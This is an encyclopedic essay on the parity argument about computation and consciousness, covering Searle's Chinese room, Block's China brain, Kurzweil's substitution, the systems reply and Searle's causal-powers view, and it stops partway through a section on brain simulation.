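# If algorithms cannot be conscious, can signalling between neurons be? The parity argument about computation and the brain

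## Algorithms, neural signals and the argument that links them

The parity argument, in the philosophy of mind, is a reply to some philosophers and scientists who think no computation could be conscious. They argue that a computer changes one pattern of symbols or voltages into another according to rules, and nothing inside it understands what the patterns stand for, so there is no reason to expect feeling to appear, however long the program or fast the machine. The parity argument replies that brains also work by passing signals between parts that understand nothing. A neuron takes in and gives out pulses, and it understands no more of what they are about than a transistor does. If that is a good reason to deny that computers are conscious, it is an equally good reason to deny that people are, and since people are conscious, there must be a mistake in the reasoning.

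### The terms

The parity argument is about phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be in a state, such as feeling pain or seeing red. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what different theories take consciousness to depend on, distinguishes this from access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for information that a system can use to reason, report and guide action. A robot might have access consciousness of damage to its arm, in that it reports the damage and pulls the arm away, yet feel nothing.

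An algorithm is a finite set of rules that determines each step of a process from the form of its inputs and its current state. Bubble sort, for example, puts a list of numbers in order. It compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the larger comes first, then does the same with the second and third, and so on to the end of the list. It repeats this process until a pass makes no swaps. The list 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 3, 2 and then 1, 2, 3, and a second pass changes nothing. Someone can follow these rules without knowing whether the numbers are ages or prices. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that other methods, such as merge sort, produce the same sorted list by different steps. Two systems can therefore produce the same outputs while running different algorithms, so anyone who ties consciousness to computation has to decide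 whether the steps matter or only the results.

An algorithm does nothing until a physical system carries it out. The relation between an abstract computation and the system whose states carry it out is called implementation, and the system's physical material and processes are the substrate. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (Klatzmann and Doerig, 2026) gives the example of an AND gate, which produces an output only when both of its inputs are on and can be built from an electrical circuit or from water pipes. In the circuit, two switches sit one behind the other on a single wire, so current gets through only if both are closed. In the plumbing, two valves sit one behind the other on a single pipe, so water gets through only if both are open. Both systems implement the same rule in different substrates.

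What makes a physical system implement one algorithm rather than another is less clear than the example suggests. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle held that it depends on how an observer interprets the system. Others, including David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini, argue that it depends on the system's causal structure, which on some accounts includes what the system would have done given different inputs.

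### How one neuron affects another

When a neuron is at rest, the inside of its outer membrane is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) below the outside. Other neurons contact it at junctions called synapses, and a single cell may have thousands of them. A signal arriving at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage, usually by less than a millivolt, and the change fades within tens of milliseconds. Changes that overlap in time add together.

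If the sum raises the voltage to a threshold, about 55 millivolts below the outside, channels in the membrane open and sodium ions rush in. This raises the voltage further, which opens more channels. The voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts and falls back within a millisecond or two. This jump, called a spike or action potential, is all-or-none, so an input just short of the threshold produces no spike and an input far above it produces a spike of ordinary size. A strong input that lasts will, however, produce more spikes per second.

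The spike runs along the cell's output fibre, the axon, to its endings. There it causes small sacs to release a chemical, the transmitter, into the narrow gap at the next synapse. The transmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the next cell. Depending on their type, these receptors push that cell's voltage up or down, and the sequence begins again.

A rough formula captures the part of this that resembles a computation. Let xᵢ be 1 if input i has just delivered a spike and 0 if it has not, let wᵢ be the size of the push that this input gives (negative if it pushes down), and let θ be the rise needed to reach threshold. The neuron fires when

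w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ.

Take a cell with two inputs that each push up by 10 millivolts, and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. One input alone gives 10, and the cell stays silent. Both together give 20, and it fires. This cell is an AND gate in a third substrate. (Real pushes are much smaller, so a real cell normally needs many inputs at once.)

The formula leaves out much, including slow chemical effects and signals that vary in strength, and people dispute whether "algorithm" is the right word for what remains. Even with these details added, what the receiving cell does depends on how much transmitter arrives, and where and when. It makes no difference to that cell whether the spike that released the transmitter began with a burnt finger or a surgeon's electrode, as long as the same transmitter arrives at the same moment. This is why people compare neurons with the parts of a computer.

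### Two views of what consciousness depends on

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is whatever state is caused by damage and in turn causes wincing, avoidance and the wish for it to stop. Chandaria and colleagues compare this with a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computational functionalism is a narrower view. It holds that the relevant roles are roles in a computation, and that carrying out the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the substrate. A computational functionalist can deny that an adding machine is conscious, since addition is presumably not the right computation. They can also deny that a digital computer could be conscious, because the right computation might, as Campero and colleagues note, be an analogue one, which works with continuous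 quantities. Chandaria and colleagues find computational functionalism especially common among computer scientists, and trace this partly to the idea that brains obey physical laws and that a computer can calculate what physical laws bring about. They show that applying this idea to minds requires three separate claims, any of which can be doubted while accepting the others: the relevant workings of the brain are computable in principle, the simulation is feasible on hardware that someone could build, and the simulation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on.

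Biological naturalism holds that consciousness depends on causal properties of brains or living bodies, and that carrying out a computation does not guarantee those properties. Searle gave the view its best-known form. He used the term "causal powers" for whatever physical capacities of brains produce mental states. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), he argued that an electric engine can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine only if it has at least an equivalent power output, whatever its mechanism, and that anything with a mind must likewise have powers equivalent to a brain's. Searle thought that silicon chips or vacuum tubes might turn out to have these powers, and that nobody yet knew, but he denied that they could have them just by running a program. Others look beyond the brain to the whole organism. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) lists Anil Seth and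 Evan Thompson among those who tie consciousness to metabolism and to the way living things maintain themselves.

### The Chinese room

Searle set out the most famous argument against computation as a basis for the mind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His immediate target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether he ate the hamburger, they answer that he did not, although this is not stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer, and enthusiasts concluded that the machine literally understood the story.

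Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to work out which Chinese characters to hand back in response to which others, identifying them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and what he hands back answers. Eventually the rules become so good, and he follows them so quickly, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he still understands no Chinese. The rules are the program, and he does everything a computer does when it runs them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He thought a more sophisticated program would not help either, because a person could follow its rules too without understanding any Chinese.

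In 1984 Searle condensed the point into an argument with three premises, which he repeated in 1990: programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and form by itself neither amounts to content nor suffices for it. He concluded that a program by itself does not suffice for a mind.

"Formal" here means that the rules identify symbols by shape or position, not by meaning. It is supposed to be obvious that minds have contents, since a thought about the last election is about the election. The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which the room is meant to support. In 1990 Searle added a case in which the man in the room treats the characters as chess moves, while somebody watching through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. The shuffling of symbols is the same throughout, and nothing in it determines whether the symbols represent Chinese conversation, chess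 or share prices.

These arguments concern understanding, and more broadly intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is about something. Searle later extended his conclusion to consciousness, and by 2010 he was describing the Chinese room as a proof that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the original argument does not directly support this extension. Someone could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be about as conscious as a dog and understand no language. The chess example has the same limit. It may show that symbols do not fix their own meaning, but a pain is not a symbol that needs interpreting, so whether a system feels pain is a separate question. An argument about consciousness needs the further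 premise that form alone does not suffice for feeling, and that premise needs its own support.

Much of that support comes from an older intuition. In the *Monadology*, Gottfried Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until they could walk into it as into a mill. They would find parts pushing on one another and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception could not belong to any machine. The encyclopedia applies the exercise to a brain, where a visitor walking between the neurons would see, at most, squirts of transmitter. The intuition therefore counts against neurons as much as against computer chips. Leibniz could accept this because he thought that perception belonged to simple substances without parts, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Searle did, that brains are conscious machines.

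### The argument in steps

The parity argument turns that awkwardness into a proof that something has to give.

1. No algorithmic process can be conscious.
2. Signalling between neurons is an algorithmic process.
3. Our consciousness consists in that signalling.
4. So we are not conscious.
5. But we are conscious, so at least one of (1), (2) and (3) is false.

Searle reported a version of the parity argument in 1980, as an objection he had met at Berkeley and MIT. Suppose a program reproduced every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker following a story. According to the objection, if we deny that the machine understands the story, we must also deny that the speaker does. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and writer, later made a similar argument by applying Searle's Chinese room argument to the brain.

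"Process" in (1) and (2) has to mean the whole pattern of signalling, not the exchange at a single synapse, which nobody thinks is conscious. "Consists in" is stronger than "depends on". If the signalling merely caused consciousness, as a flame causes smoke, we could be conscious even if (1) and (2) were both true. Searle defended only a weaker reading of (1), that no process is conscious merely because it is algorithmic, and (4) does not follow from that reading.

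Read strictly, the steps are valid, but they do not show which premise to reject. People who press the argument reject (1), because they think neuroscience supports (2) and (3) while little more than intuition supports (1). Someone more confident in (1) can use the same steps to argue that a conscious brain involves more than signalling. Even if (1) is false, it follows only that some algorithmic process can be conscious, not that any computer runs such a process now or ever will.

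Computational functionalists deny (1), since they think that running the right algorithm is enough for consciousness. The physicist Roger Penrose denies (2) because he thinks consciousness draws on physics that no algorithm can reproduce. People who think the brain's processing is analogue in a way that no list of discrete steps captures also deny (2). Biological naturalists deny (3) if "signalling" means only the pattern of the signals, because they attribute consciousness to the biology that produces the pattern. Dualists deny (3) because they think the mind is not physical at all. Illusionists such as the philosopher Keith Frankish object to (5), because they hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist and that brains instead produce a powerful impression of having it.

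## The functionalist case: objections to computation apply to neurons too

Kurzweil makes the parity argument by rewriting a passage in which Searle explains why a computer that performs well still understands nothing. He replaced "computer" with "human brain" and "formal symbols" with "neurotransmitter concentrations and related mechanisms", and left the rest unchanged. He wrote this version for *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, a book in which he answered his critics, and Amara Angelica (2001) posted excerpts to a mailing list that July under the heading *RE: Tech Review contra Kurzweil and self as software*.

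| Searle on the computer | Kurzweil on the brain |
|---|---|
| It succeeds by manipulating formal symbols. | It succeeds by manipulating neurotransmitter concentrations. |
| The symbols are "quite meaningless". | The concentrations are "quite meaningless". |
| The symbols have only the meaning we have attached to them. | The concentrations have only the meaning we have attached to them. |
| The computer "knows nothing of this". | The brain "knows nothing of this". |
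| It just shuffles the symbols. | It just shuffles the concentrations. |

Searle took the left-hand column to show that the computer has no understanding. By the same reasoning, the right-hand column would show that the brain has none. People do understand things, so either the reasoning is bad or at least one line is true of computers but false of brains.

The line about attached meanings is the weakest match. Engineers decided that a pattern of voltages would stand for the letter A, but nobody decided what the neurotransmitter at a synapse would stand for. Kurzweil needs only the claim that neurotransmitter has no meaning in itself. He thinks meaning emerges from the brain's complex patterns of activity and could emerge from patterns in a machine too. The mismatch may still help Searle, who thinks thoughts have their meaning without anyone assigning it and a computer's symbols never do.

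The line about what the brain knows may be true and harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Boden held that people, not brains, understand English, and that the brain makes their understanding possible. Searle himself objects to the first and last lines. He denies that a brain understands by shuffling anything, because he thinks running a program is not what makes a brain conscious.

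The substitution depends only on the claim that the brain's parts are as meaningless as a computer's. It does not require step (2) of the parity argument, that signalling between neurons is algorithmic. Kurzweil agreed with Searle that orderly, sequential symbol processing could not recreate true thinking. He expected thinking machines to copy the brain's parallel and partly analogue organisation, and he called this a "functionally equivalent recreation" to distinguish it from a mere simulation.

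Even if Kurzweil is right that something is wrong with Searle's passage, the substitution does not show what. Searle may be reasoning badly from parts to wholes, or mistaking a failure to explain consciousness for a reason to deny it. Some critics also accuse him of asking machines for evidence that nobody asks of people. Each of these objections leads to a different argument, which would prove something different.

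### Parts and wholes

Kurzweil wrote, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had said much the same of their own brains in 1990. If a whole could understand only what its parts understand, nobody would understand anything. The same inference from parts to whole fails for many other properties, such as weight, since a lorry can weigh twenty tonnes even if every part weighs less than one.

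The systems reply applies this point to the Chinese room. The man is one component of a system that also contains the rule book, the stored Chinese characters and a lot of scratch paper. Its proponents concede that the man does not understand Chinese but hold that the whole system does. The roboticist Hans Moravec described the scale of such a system in *Letter from Hans Moravec* (1999), a response to Searle's review of a book by Kurzweil. He estimated that a person working by rote might need 50,000 years and billions of notes to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Moravec thought that the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, and that Searle was wrong to look for it in the man's head.

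Searle said he was almost embarrassed to answer the theory that although a man does not understand Chinese, the man and some bits of paper together might. In a similar complaint to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that the paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain, however big the program. Dennett replied that Searle had misunderstood, since nobody claims that the larger system improves the man on his own. Likewise, being among billions of other neurons does not give a single neuron any understanding of English.

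Searle's main answer was to put the whole system inside the man. Suppose he memorises the rules and the characters, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. He still has no idea what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. Searle concluded that the system does not understand Chinese, because it is just a part of the man, who doesn't understand Chinese either.

The original objection was to inferring that a whole lacks understanding because one of its parts lacks it. In the memorising case, Searle makes the reverse inference, that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man himself does not. This inference is also unsafe. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example of catching a cricket ball, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some module in a fielder's brain may solve the equations needed to get his hand to the right place, though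 the fielder could not solve them himself and might not recognise them on paper. Similarly, something in Searle's head might understand Chinese although Searle does not.

Searle had foreseen the suggestion that the man would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they would not be remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that a story is about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". This fairly describes what the man knows about the Chinese characters, but it answers the suggestion only if nothing in him knows more about them than he does, which Copeland and others dispute.

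The philosopher David Cole argued in the 1990s that Searle's story seems convincing partly because it says so little about the conversation. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will depend on the program and its stored information, not on Searle's own height, memories or opinions. Cole concluded that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle. He added that one program might answer questions in both Chinese and Korean, with a different set of memories for each language and each speaker denying any knowledge of the other's language. That would be evidence of two minds, neither of them Searle's.

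This is known as the virtual mind reply. Chalmers, who accepts a version of it, compares the man to a demon who merely makes the right causes follow one another. The demon has experiences of his own, but we cannot tell from them what other experiences, if any, the process he operates produces. Penrose imagines the room enlarged to the size of India, with the Indian population doing the processing. He finds it very hard to believe that carrying out an algorithm creates a disembodied understanding that the people carrying it out are unaware of.

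Cole's conclusion is conditional, and Searle can fairly ask for a reason to think anyone in the room understands Chinese at all. He said the only grounds offered were the right inputs and outputs with a program in between, and that treating these as sufficient assumed what the thought experiment had put in doubt. He also thought these grounds would attribute understanding to too many things. His stomach can be described as processing information, so it runs any number of programs, yet nobody thinks it understands anything. A computational functionalist can answer that only the right program matters and that no stomach runs it. Searle replied to a version of this that observers could treat what goes into and out of his digestive organs as information if they liked. The functionalist therefore has to hold that which program a system runs depends on its causes and effects, not on how people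 interpret it.

If the systems reply is sound, the man's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that the system does not understand it. Searle's third premise, that form does not suffice for content, then loses its most vivid support. But the comparison with neurons cannot show that the system understands Chinese. We know that the neurons' lack of understanding does not matter because we already know that the whole person understands English, and we have no such knowledge about the room.

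### Conscious neurons, students and telephone callers

Unlike a real computer, the Chinese room has a person as one of its parts. We can ask him whether he understands Chinese, and his answer seems like first-hand evidence about the whole system. In *Thought and thought experiments*, Cole (1984) gave the brain conscious parts too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and fully aware of what it was doing. It would notice neurotransmitter arriving from its neighbours, then feel itself fire and release neurotransmitter to other cells.

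Cole thought these neurons would find it implausible that together they produced a person who understood English, since none of them understands English and all any of them ever does is get wet and squirt. If they happened to think in Chinese, they might be as sure that no English speaker was present as Searle is that no Chinese speaker is in the room. They would be wrong, because Cole exists and speaks English.

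Cole concluded that we should not trust an implementer's intuitions about what the whole system can do. A biological naturalist can accept this. Conscious neurons would still have whatever causal powers neurons have, so their mistake about the whole brain does not show that an arrangement of something else would produce a person.

Other writers have used large groups of people to argue for the opposite conclusion. In 1961 the Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published "The Game", a story in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each student receives binary numbers from someone nearby, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. One character concludes that even the most perfect simulation of machine thinking is not itself thinking.

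The stadium is a weak test of that claim because it is far from a perfect simulation of a mind. The students carry out only one translation, and a computational functionalist can agree that nobody and nothing in the stadium understood Portuguese, just as an adding machine does not understand money. The functionalist would still need to explain a crowd that copied a brain.

In 1978, Ned Block described a thought experiment in which every citizen of China receives a list of telephone numbers. At a set time, some citizens call the people on their lists, and anyone who receives a call then phones the people on their own list, without needing to say anything. The organisers design the lists so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of neural activity in someone who is in pain. In a closer copy, each citizen would make calls only after receiving enough of them, as a neuron fires only once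 its input reaches a threshold. If pain is just a state with the right role, the nation seems to be in pain, even though every citizen may feel well. The philosopher Lawrence Davis had made a similar point in a 1974 talk about a giant robot run from offices full of staff. If functionalism were true, the staff's businesslike routines would amount to real pain.

Cole's neuron example addresses only part of this. A caller who insisted that the nation felt nothing would be no better placed to know than one of Cole's neurons. However, Block's case does not depend on what the callers think. The reader sees the whole arrangement from outside and still finds it hard to believe that there is any pain beyond what the individual citizens feel. Copeland is right that the citizens' ignorance does not entail that the whole lacks a mind, but Block needs to claim only that such a mind is implausible.

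Some functionalists accept the result. Dennett thought that such a system would have mental states. Kurzweil imagined a still larger crowd, a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, and wrote that we can no more say it is not conscious than we can say so of other processes. Functionalists can also give reasons to distrust our reaction. China had roughly a billion people in 1978, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the nation could imitate only a small part of a brain. It would also do so very slowly. If each call took ten seconds and the neural event it copied took a thousandth of a second, one second of pain would last nearly three hours. Nobody has experience of judging whether something that large and slow is in pain.

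The psychologist Steven Pinker cites a science-fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think, because our heads are full of meat. Most readers feel roughly the same way about telephones. The aliens are wrong, so this kind of reaction is not a reliable guide. But discrediting the feeling that the nation is not in pain gives no reason to think that it is in pain. A functionalist who says the nation is in pain does so because the theory implies it, and someone who doubts the theory can reasonably count that implication against it.

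Cole's neurons and Block's callers are both very large groups of conscious individuals who pass signals in the pattern of a human brain, though none of them knows what is going on. Cole introduces a person before revealing what he is made of, whereas Block describes the components first and then asks whether there is a person. Anyone who thinks that only the pattern matters has to give the same answer in both cases. A biological naturalist can give different answers, because Cole's individuals are brain cells and Block's are citizens with telephones. Cuda (1985) objected that Searle's main support for requiring the right material is the strangeness of such cases, and tried to remove that strangeness by imagining a brain in which tiny people take over from the neurons step by step.

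### The failure to explain

The doubt about Block's nation resembles Leibniz's doubt about his mill. Leibniz complained that nothing among the mill's parts explained a perception, not that the parts knew nothing, so the systems reply does not answer him. A visitor can look at the whole mill, and at the pattern of its movements over time, and still not see why any of it should feel like something.

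The parity argument turns the complaint on the brain. It can be set out as follows.

1. If we cannot see how a process could produce feeling, we should conclude that it does not.
2. We cannot see how the chemistry of neurons could produce feeling.
3. So we should conclude that the chemistry of neurons does not produce feeling.

Most people who deny that computers could be conscious, Searle included, think that brains produce feeling and so reject (3). In The New York Review of Books, Searle called it an amazing fact that brain processes cause everything in our conscious life. Most of these people also accept (2). Searle (1998) wrote that explaining exactly how neurobiological processes cause consciousness would be the most important scientific discovery of the present era, and he was not certain that neurons and synapses were even the right parts to look at. Since (3) follows from (1) and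 (2), anyone who accepts (2) and rejects (3) has to give up (1). Without (1), our failure to see how computation could produce feeling is no longer a reason to say that it does not.

This version does not require the brain to be a computer. If neurons turned out to work by continuous chemical changes that no algorithm captured, or by some undiscovered physics, a visitor would see more kinds of process but still not see a feeling. So denying step (2) of the original parity argument, that neural signalling is algorithmic, avoids that argument but not this version of it.

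Searle's water pipes are a good test because he invented them to show what a simulation leaves out. He replaced a program that copied a Chinese speaker's neuron firings with a man who opens and closes valves in an enormous set of pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the Chinese answers come out. He said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. This conclusion rests on the feeling that waterworks do not understand things. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it no longer rests on the man's own ignorance, since he only works the valves. Someone who had never met a human being might have the same feeling about a brain, which is a kilogram and a half of damp tissue.

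If sound, the explanatory version shows that neither biology nor computation can explain why anything feels like something, so neither side can use the other's failure as an objection. It does not show that computation is sufficient for consciousness. Before anyone knew about oxygen, people knew that wood burns because they had seen it, and their inability to explain it did not imply that granite would burn too. Each of us likewise has reason to connect consciousness with a brain before any theory explains the connection, but no such reason to connect it with a program.

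Searle could also argue that although we do not yet know how chemistry produces feeling, we can see that computation could not, because a program consists only of form and form is never enough. If he is right about form, functionalists face a proof against their view, while those who appeal to chemistry face only an unanswered question.

The Churchlands tried to show that an argument of this form can seem like a proof and still be wrong. In the 1860s the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed, correctly, that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic who replies that electricity and magnetism are forces, that light's essential property is brightness, and that forces by themselves neither amount to brightness nor suffice for it. These steps match Searle's three premises. To support the last one, the critic waves a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell,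 this should produce electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that light cannot be electromagnetic.

The critic overlooks scale. Waving a magnet three times a second does produce electromagnetic waves, but each wave is about 100,000 kilometres long. Waves of visible light are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long and oscillate more than a hundred trillion times faster. The room therefore contains the same kind of waves as light, but no eye can detect them. Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake when he slows a mind's computations to the speed of a man looking things up in a book, because we expect understanding to be fast.

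Functionalists disagree about how much speed matters. Dennett thinks speed is essential to intelligence, because an animal that takes a week to notice a predator is not clever in any useful sense. Tim Maudlin replies that slowness does not rule out thought or consciousness. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. On Maudlin's view, the slow room may understand even if it seems to us that it doesn't. Dennett's point leaves open the possibility that a fast computer could be intelligent even if the room, running the same program, is too slow to be.

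The Churchlands' example shows that "forces do not suffice for brightness" can sound obvious and still be false. "Form does not suffice for content" might be false in the same way, so Searle can't rely on its seeming obvious. But we know the critic in the dark room is wrong because physicists had other evidence. Maxwell calculated from electrical measurements how fast his waves should travel, and the answer matched the speed of light. Later, Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electromagnetic waves too long to see. No comparable theory predicts which computations feel like something, and we have no instrument for detecting any such feelings. The luminous room is therefore only a reason not to dismiss computational functionalism.

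The Churchlands did not think that just any program would be enough, either. They agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and thought it used the wrong kind of computation. They described the brain as a network that transforms large sets of numbers in parallel rather than manipulating sentences according to rules. They would still have to answer Block, since his callers could also carry out parallel computation.

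### Other people's minds

When a friend winces, holds her head and asks for an aspirin, we conclude that she has a headache without examining her neurons. The other minds reply, one of the objections that Searle reported in 1980, is that a machine might pass all the same tests. If behaviour is good enough evidence for the friend, it seems arbitrary to reject it for the machine.

Searle replied briefly that the question was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He thought he was attributing more than a computation and its output, since these can occur without the mental state. That may be correct, but it relies on the Chinese room having already shown that they can. Someone who was not persuaded by the Chinese room will still want to know why the same behaviour counts as evidence of mental states in people but not in computers.

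Elsewhere in the same article, Searle said that we credit dogs and monkeys with minds because we cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of stuff like ours, with eyes, noses and skin. So even if we never look at a friend's neurons, we assume that she has some. This weakens the claim that we judge by behaviour alone, but it does not show how much weight the similar stuff should carry. That question becomes pressing when something behaves as we do but is made of different stuff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes visiting aliens who talk with us fluently but do not share our biology. It would be strange, and possibly dangerous, to withhold judgement about whether they understood us until we had performed a post-mortem.

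The encyclopedia also gives an argument from evolution. If real understanding requires conscious states that do not affect behaviour, then no predator, rival or mate could have distinguished a creature with those states from one without them. Natural selection could not have favoured the conscious creature, and it starts to seem that there is no real difference between the two. A biological naturalist can reply that selection favoured brains for what they do, and that the kind of brains that evolved happen to produce consciousness as they do it. The argument is strongest against anyone who thinks both that consciousness makes no difference to behaviour and that it evolved because it was useful.

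Searle conceded that if a robot behaved just as a human does over a wide range of situations, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should give up this supposition once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did, because we would no longer need a mind to explain its behaviour.

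A supporter of the parity argument can apply this rule to people. Suppose neuroscientists could explain, spike by spike, why a woman who has burnt her hand says "that hurts". Their explanation would mention ions, transmitter and muscles, but it need not mention pain. By Searle's rule, it seems, we should then stop believing that she is in pain. Obviously we should not, so a complete account of the mechanism cannot by itself show that there is no mind. Searle would answer that her mechanism produces the pain, and that each of us knows from our own case that brains can do this. His argument would then rest on a claim about what brains produce and programs do not, rather than on the discovery that the robot had a mechanism.

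If the evidential version is sound, a machine that behaves as people do should be presumed conscious, as people are, and anyone who rejects that presumption needs a reason that would not also apply to people. The presumption would not cover Block's nation, which has no behaviour unless someone connects it to a body. It would not support computational functionalism either. A robot that passed every test might be conscious because of its program or because of some physical property of its circuits that the program did not require, and it would behave the same way in both cases.

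## Searle's reply: running a program is not what makes a brain conscious

The parity argument is aimed at people who think that no algorithmic process could be conscious, and Searle did not count himself among them. In 1980 he wrote that a digital computer could of course think, because "digital computer" can cover anything whose workings fit the description of some program. Human brains fit many such descriptions, and humans think. But he denied that anything could think "solely in virtue of" running the right program.

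### Two readings of the first premise

Step (1) of the parity argument, that no algorithmic process can be conscious, therefore has two readings. On the blanket reading, nothing that carries out an algorithm is conscious. On the weaker reading, nothing is conscious solely because it carries out an algorithm.

Simple counterexamples refute the blanket reading without any neuroscience. Someone who sorts a hand of cards by bubble sort is carrying out an algorithm while conscious. The man in the Chinese room is also conscious, since he understands his English instructions as he runs the program. If Searle had held the blanket reading, his own thought experiment would have contradicted it. The weaker reading is consistent with these cases, because nobody supposes that the sorting makes the card player conscious.

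The parity argument runs as follows on each reading.

| Step | Blanket reading | Weaker reading |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Nothing that carries out an algorithm is conscious. | Nothing is conscious solely because it carries out an algorithm. |
| (2) | Signalling between neurons carries out an algorithm. | Signalling between neurons carries out an algorithm. |
| (3) | Our consciousness consists in that signalling. | Our consciousness consists in that signalling. |
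| (4) | So we are not conscious. | So we are not conscious solely because our neurons carry out an algorithm. |
| (5) | But we are conscious. | But we are conscious. |

On the blanket reading, (4) contradicts (5), so at least one of the first three steps is false. On the weaker reading, (4) and (5) can both be true. For example, no coat keeps anyone warm solely because it is red, but a woman can be warm in a red woollen coat because the coat has other properties besides its colour. Likewise, neural signalling may carry out an algorithm and also have other properties, and Searle thought that we are conscious because of some of those. In 1990 he accepted that the brain runs a program, but held that the brain causes mental events through specific neurobiological processes.

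A supporter of the parity argument can restore the contradiction by adding a premise:

(3a) Nothing about the signalling matters to consciousness except the algorithm it carries out.

If our consciousness consists in the signalling, and only the algorithm matters, then we are conscious solely because our neurons carry out an algorithm. The weaker reading of (1) rules this out, so we would not be conscious. But Searle rejects (3a), which is roughly what computational functionalists believe about the brain. The repaired argument therefore shows that his view is incompatible with theirs, which was already known, but not that his view is inconsistent.

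The word "solely" also leaves room for a view between Searle's and the functionalists'. Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's 1980 article and defended the article for years, argues in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (2001) that Searle claimed more than he had shown. In Harnad's view, the Chinese room shows that a mind cannot be nothing but computation, but not that computation plays no part. A mind might need a program together with something else, such as senses and limbs that connect its symbols with the things they stand for. Searle wrote in 1980 that nobody had given the slightest reason to think that programs contributed anything to understanding, though he admitted that he had not demonstrated that they didn't.

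### Causal powers

Searle began his 1980 article with two claims and derived the rest from them. The first, which he took to be an empirical fact, is that certain brain processes are sufficient for mental states that are about something. The second is that running a program is never sufficient for such states. It follows that the brain does not produce them by running a program. He thought it also follows that anything else that produces them must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

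Searle used thirst as one example. When the hormone angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, certain neurons there fire and the person feels thirsty. Searle believed that every mental event, from thirst to a thought about a theorem, had a cause of this kind, and he was struck by how specific the anatomy and chemistry were. A computer, by contrast, could be made of old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills.

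Searle left open whether only living things could have minds. Martians, he suggested, might have minds even with brains made of different material from ours. He thought this had to be settled by investigation, like the question of whether photosynthesis could take place with a chemistry different from that of chlorophyll.

Searle meant the requirement of equal causal powers to be trivial, since it means only that whatever produces a mind must be able to produce a mind. A functionalist can accept the requirement and add that any machine running the right program meets it. Searle's reason for denying this is the Chinese room argument. He uses "causal powers" to name whatever programs lack if that argument works, so his appeal to causal powers is not a second argument against computation.

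### Simulation and duplication

Searle thought people expect programs to have minds because they confuse simulating a process with duplicating it. A simulated rainstorm gets no one wet, and a program that models the burning of petrol in every detail does not move a car. The simulation reproduces the form of the process, but the heat and motion depend on something else. Searle saw no reason to treat a simulated brain differently, even if the simulation were accurate for every synapse.

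Searle accused people who expect a simulated brain to produce thoughts of a hidden dualism. Nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk, so in his view these people must regard the mind as something formal that has no essential connection with the physical brain. A functionalist does not have to accept this argument, because a process can be physical without depending on one particular material. Timekeeping, for example, is physical whether a clock uses brass wheels or quartz crystals.

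Searle's examples show that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates, but some simulations do. A program that simulates a pocket calculator gives real answers to sums. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers proposes that a simulation of X is itself an X when being an X depends only on functional organisation, meaning which states cause which others. Adding depends only on organisation, while wetness also depends on what the substance is. Searle could accept Chalmers's rule and say that consciousness is like wetness, whereas functionalists think it is like adding. Searle's examples of fires and rainstorms cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree that those depend on more than organisation.

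### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Searle met a version of the parity argument at Berkeley and MIT that involved a program simulating a Chinese speaker's neuron firings. The objectors asked what difference could remain between the computer's program and the brain's at the level of the synapses.

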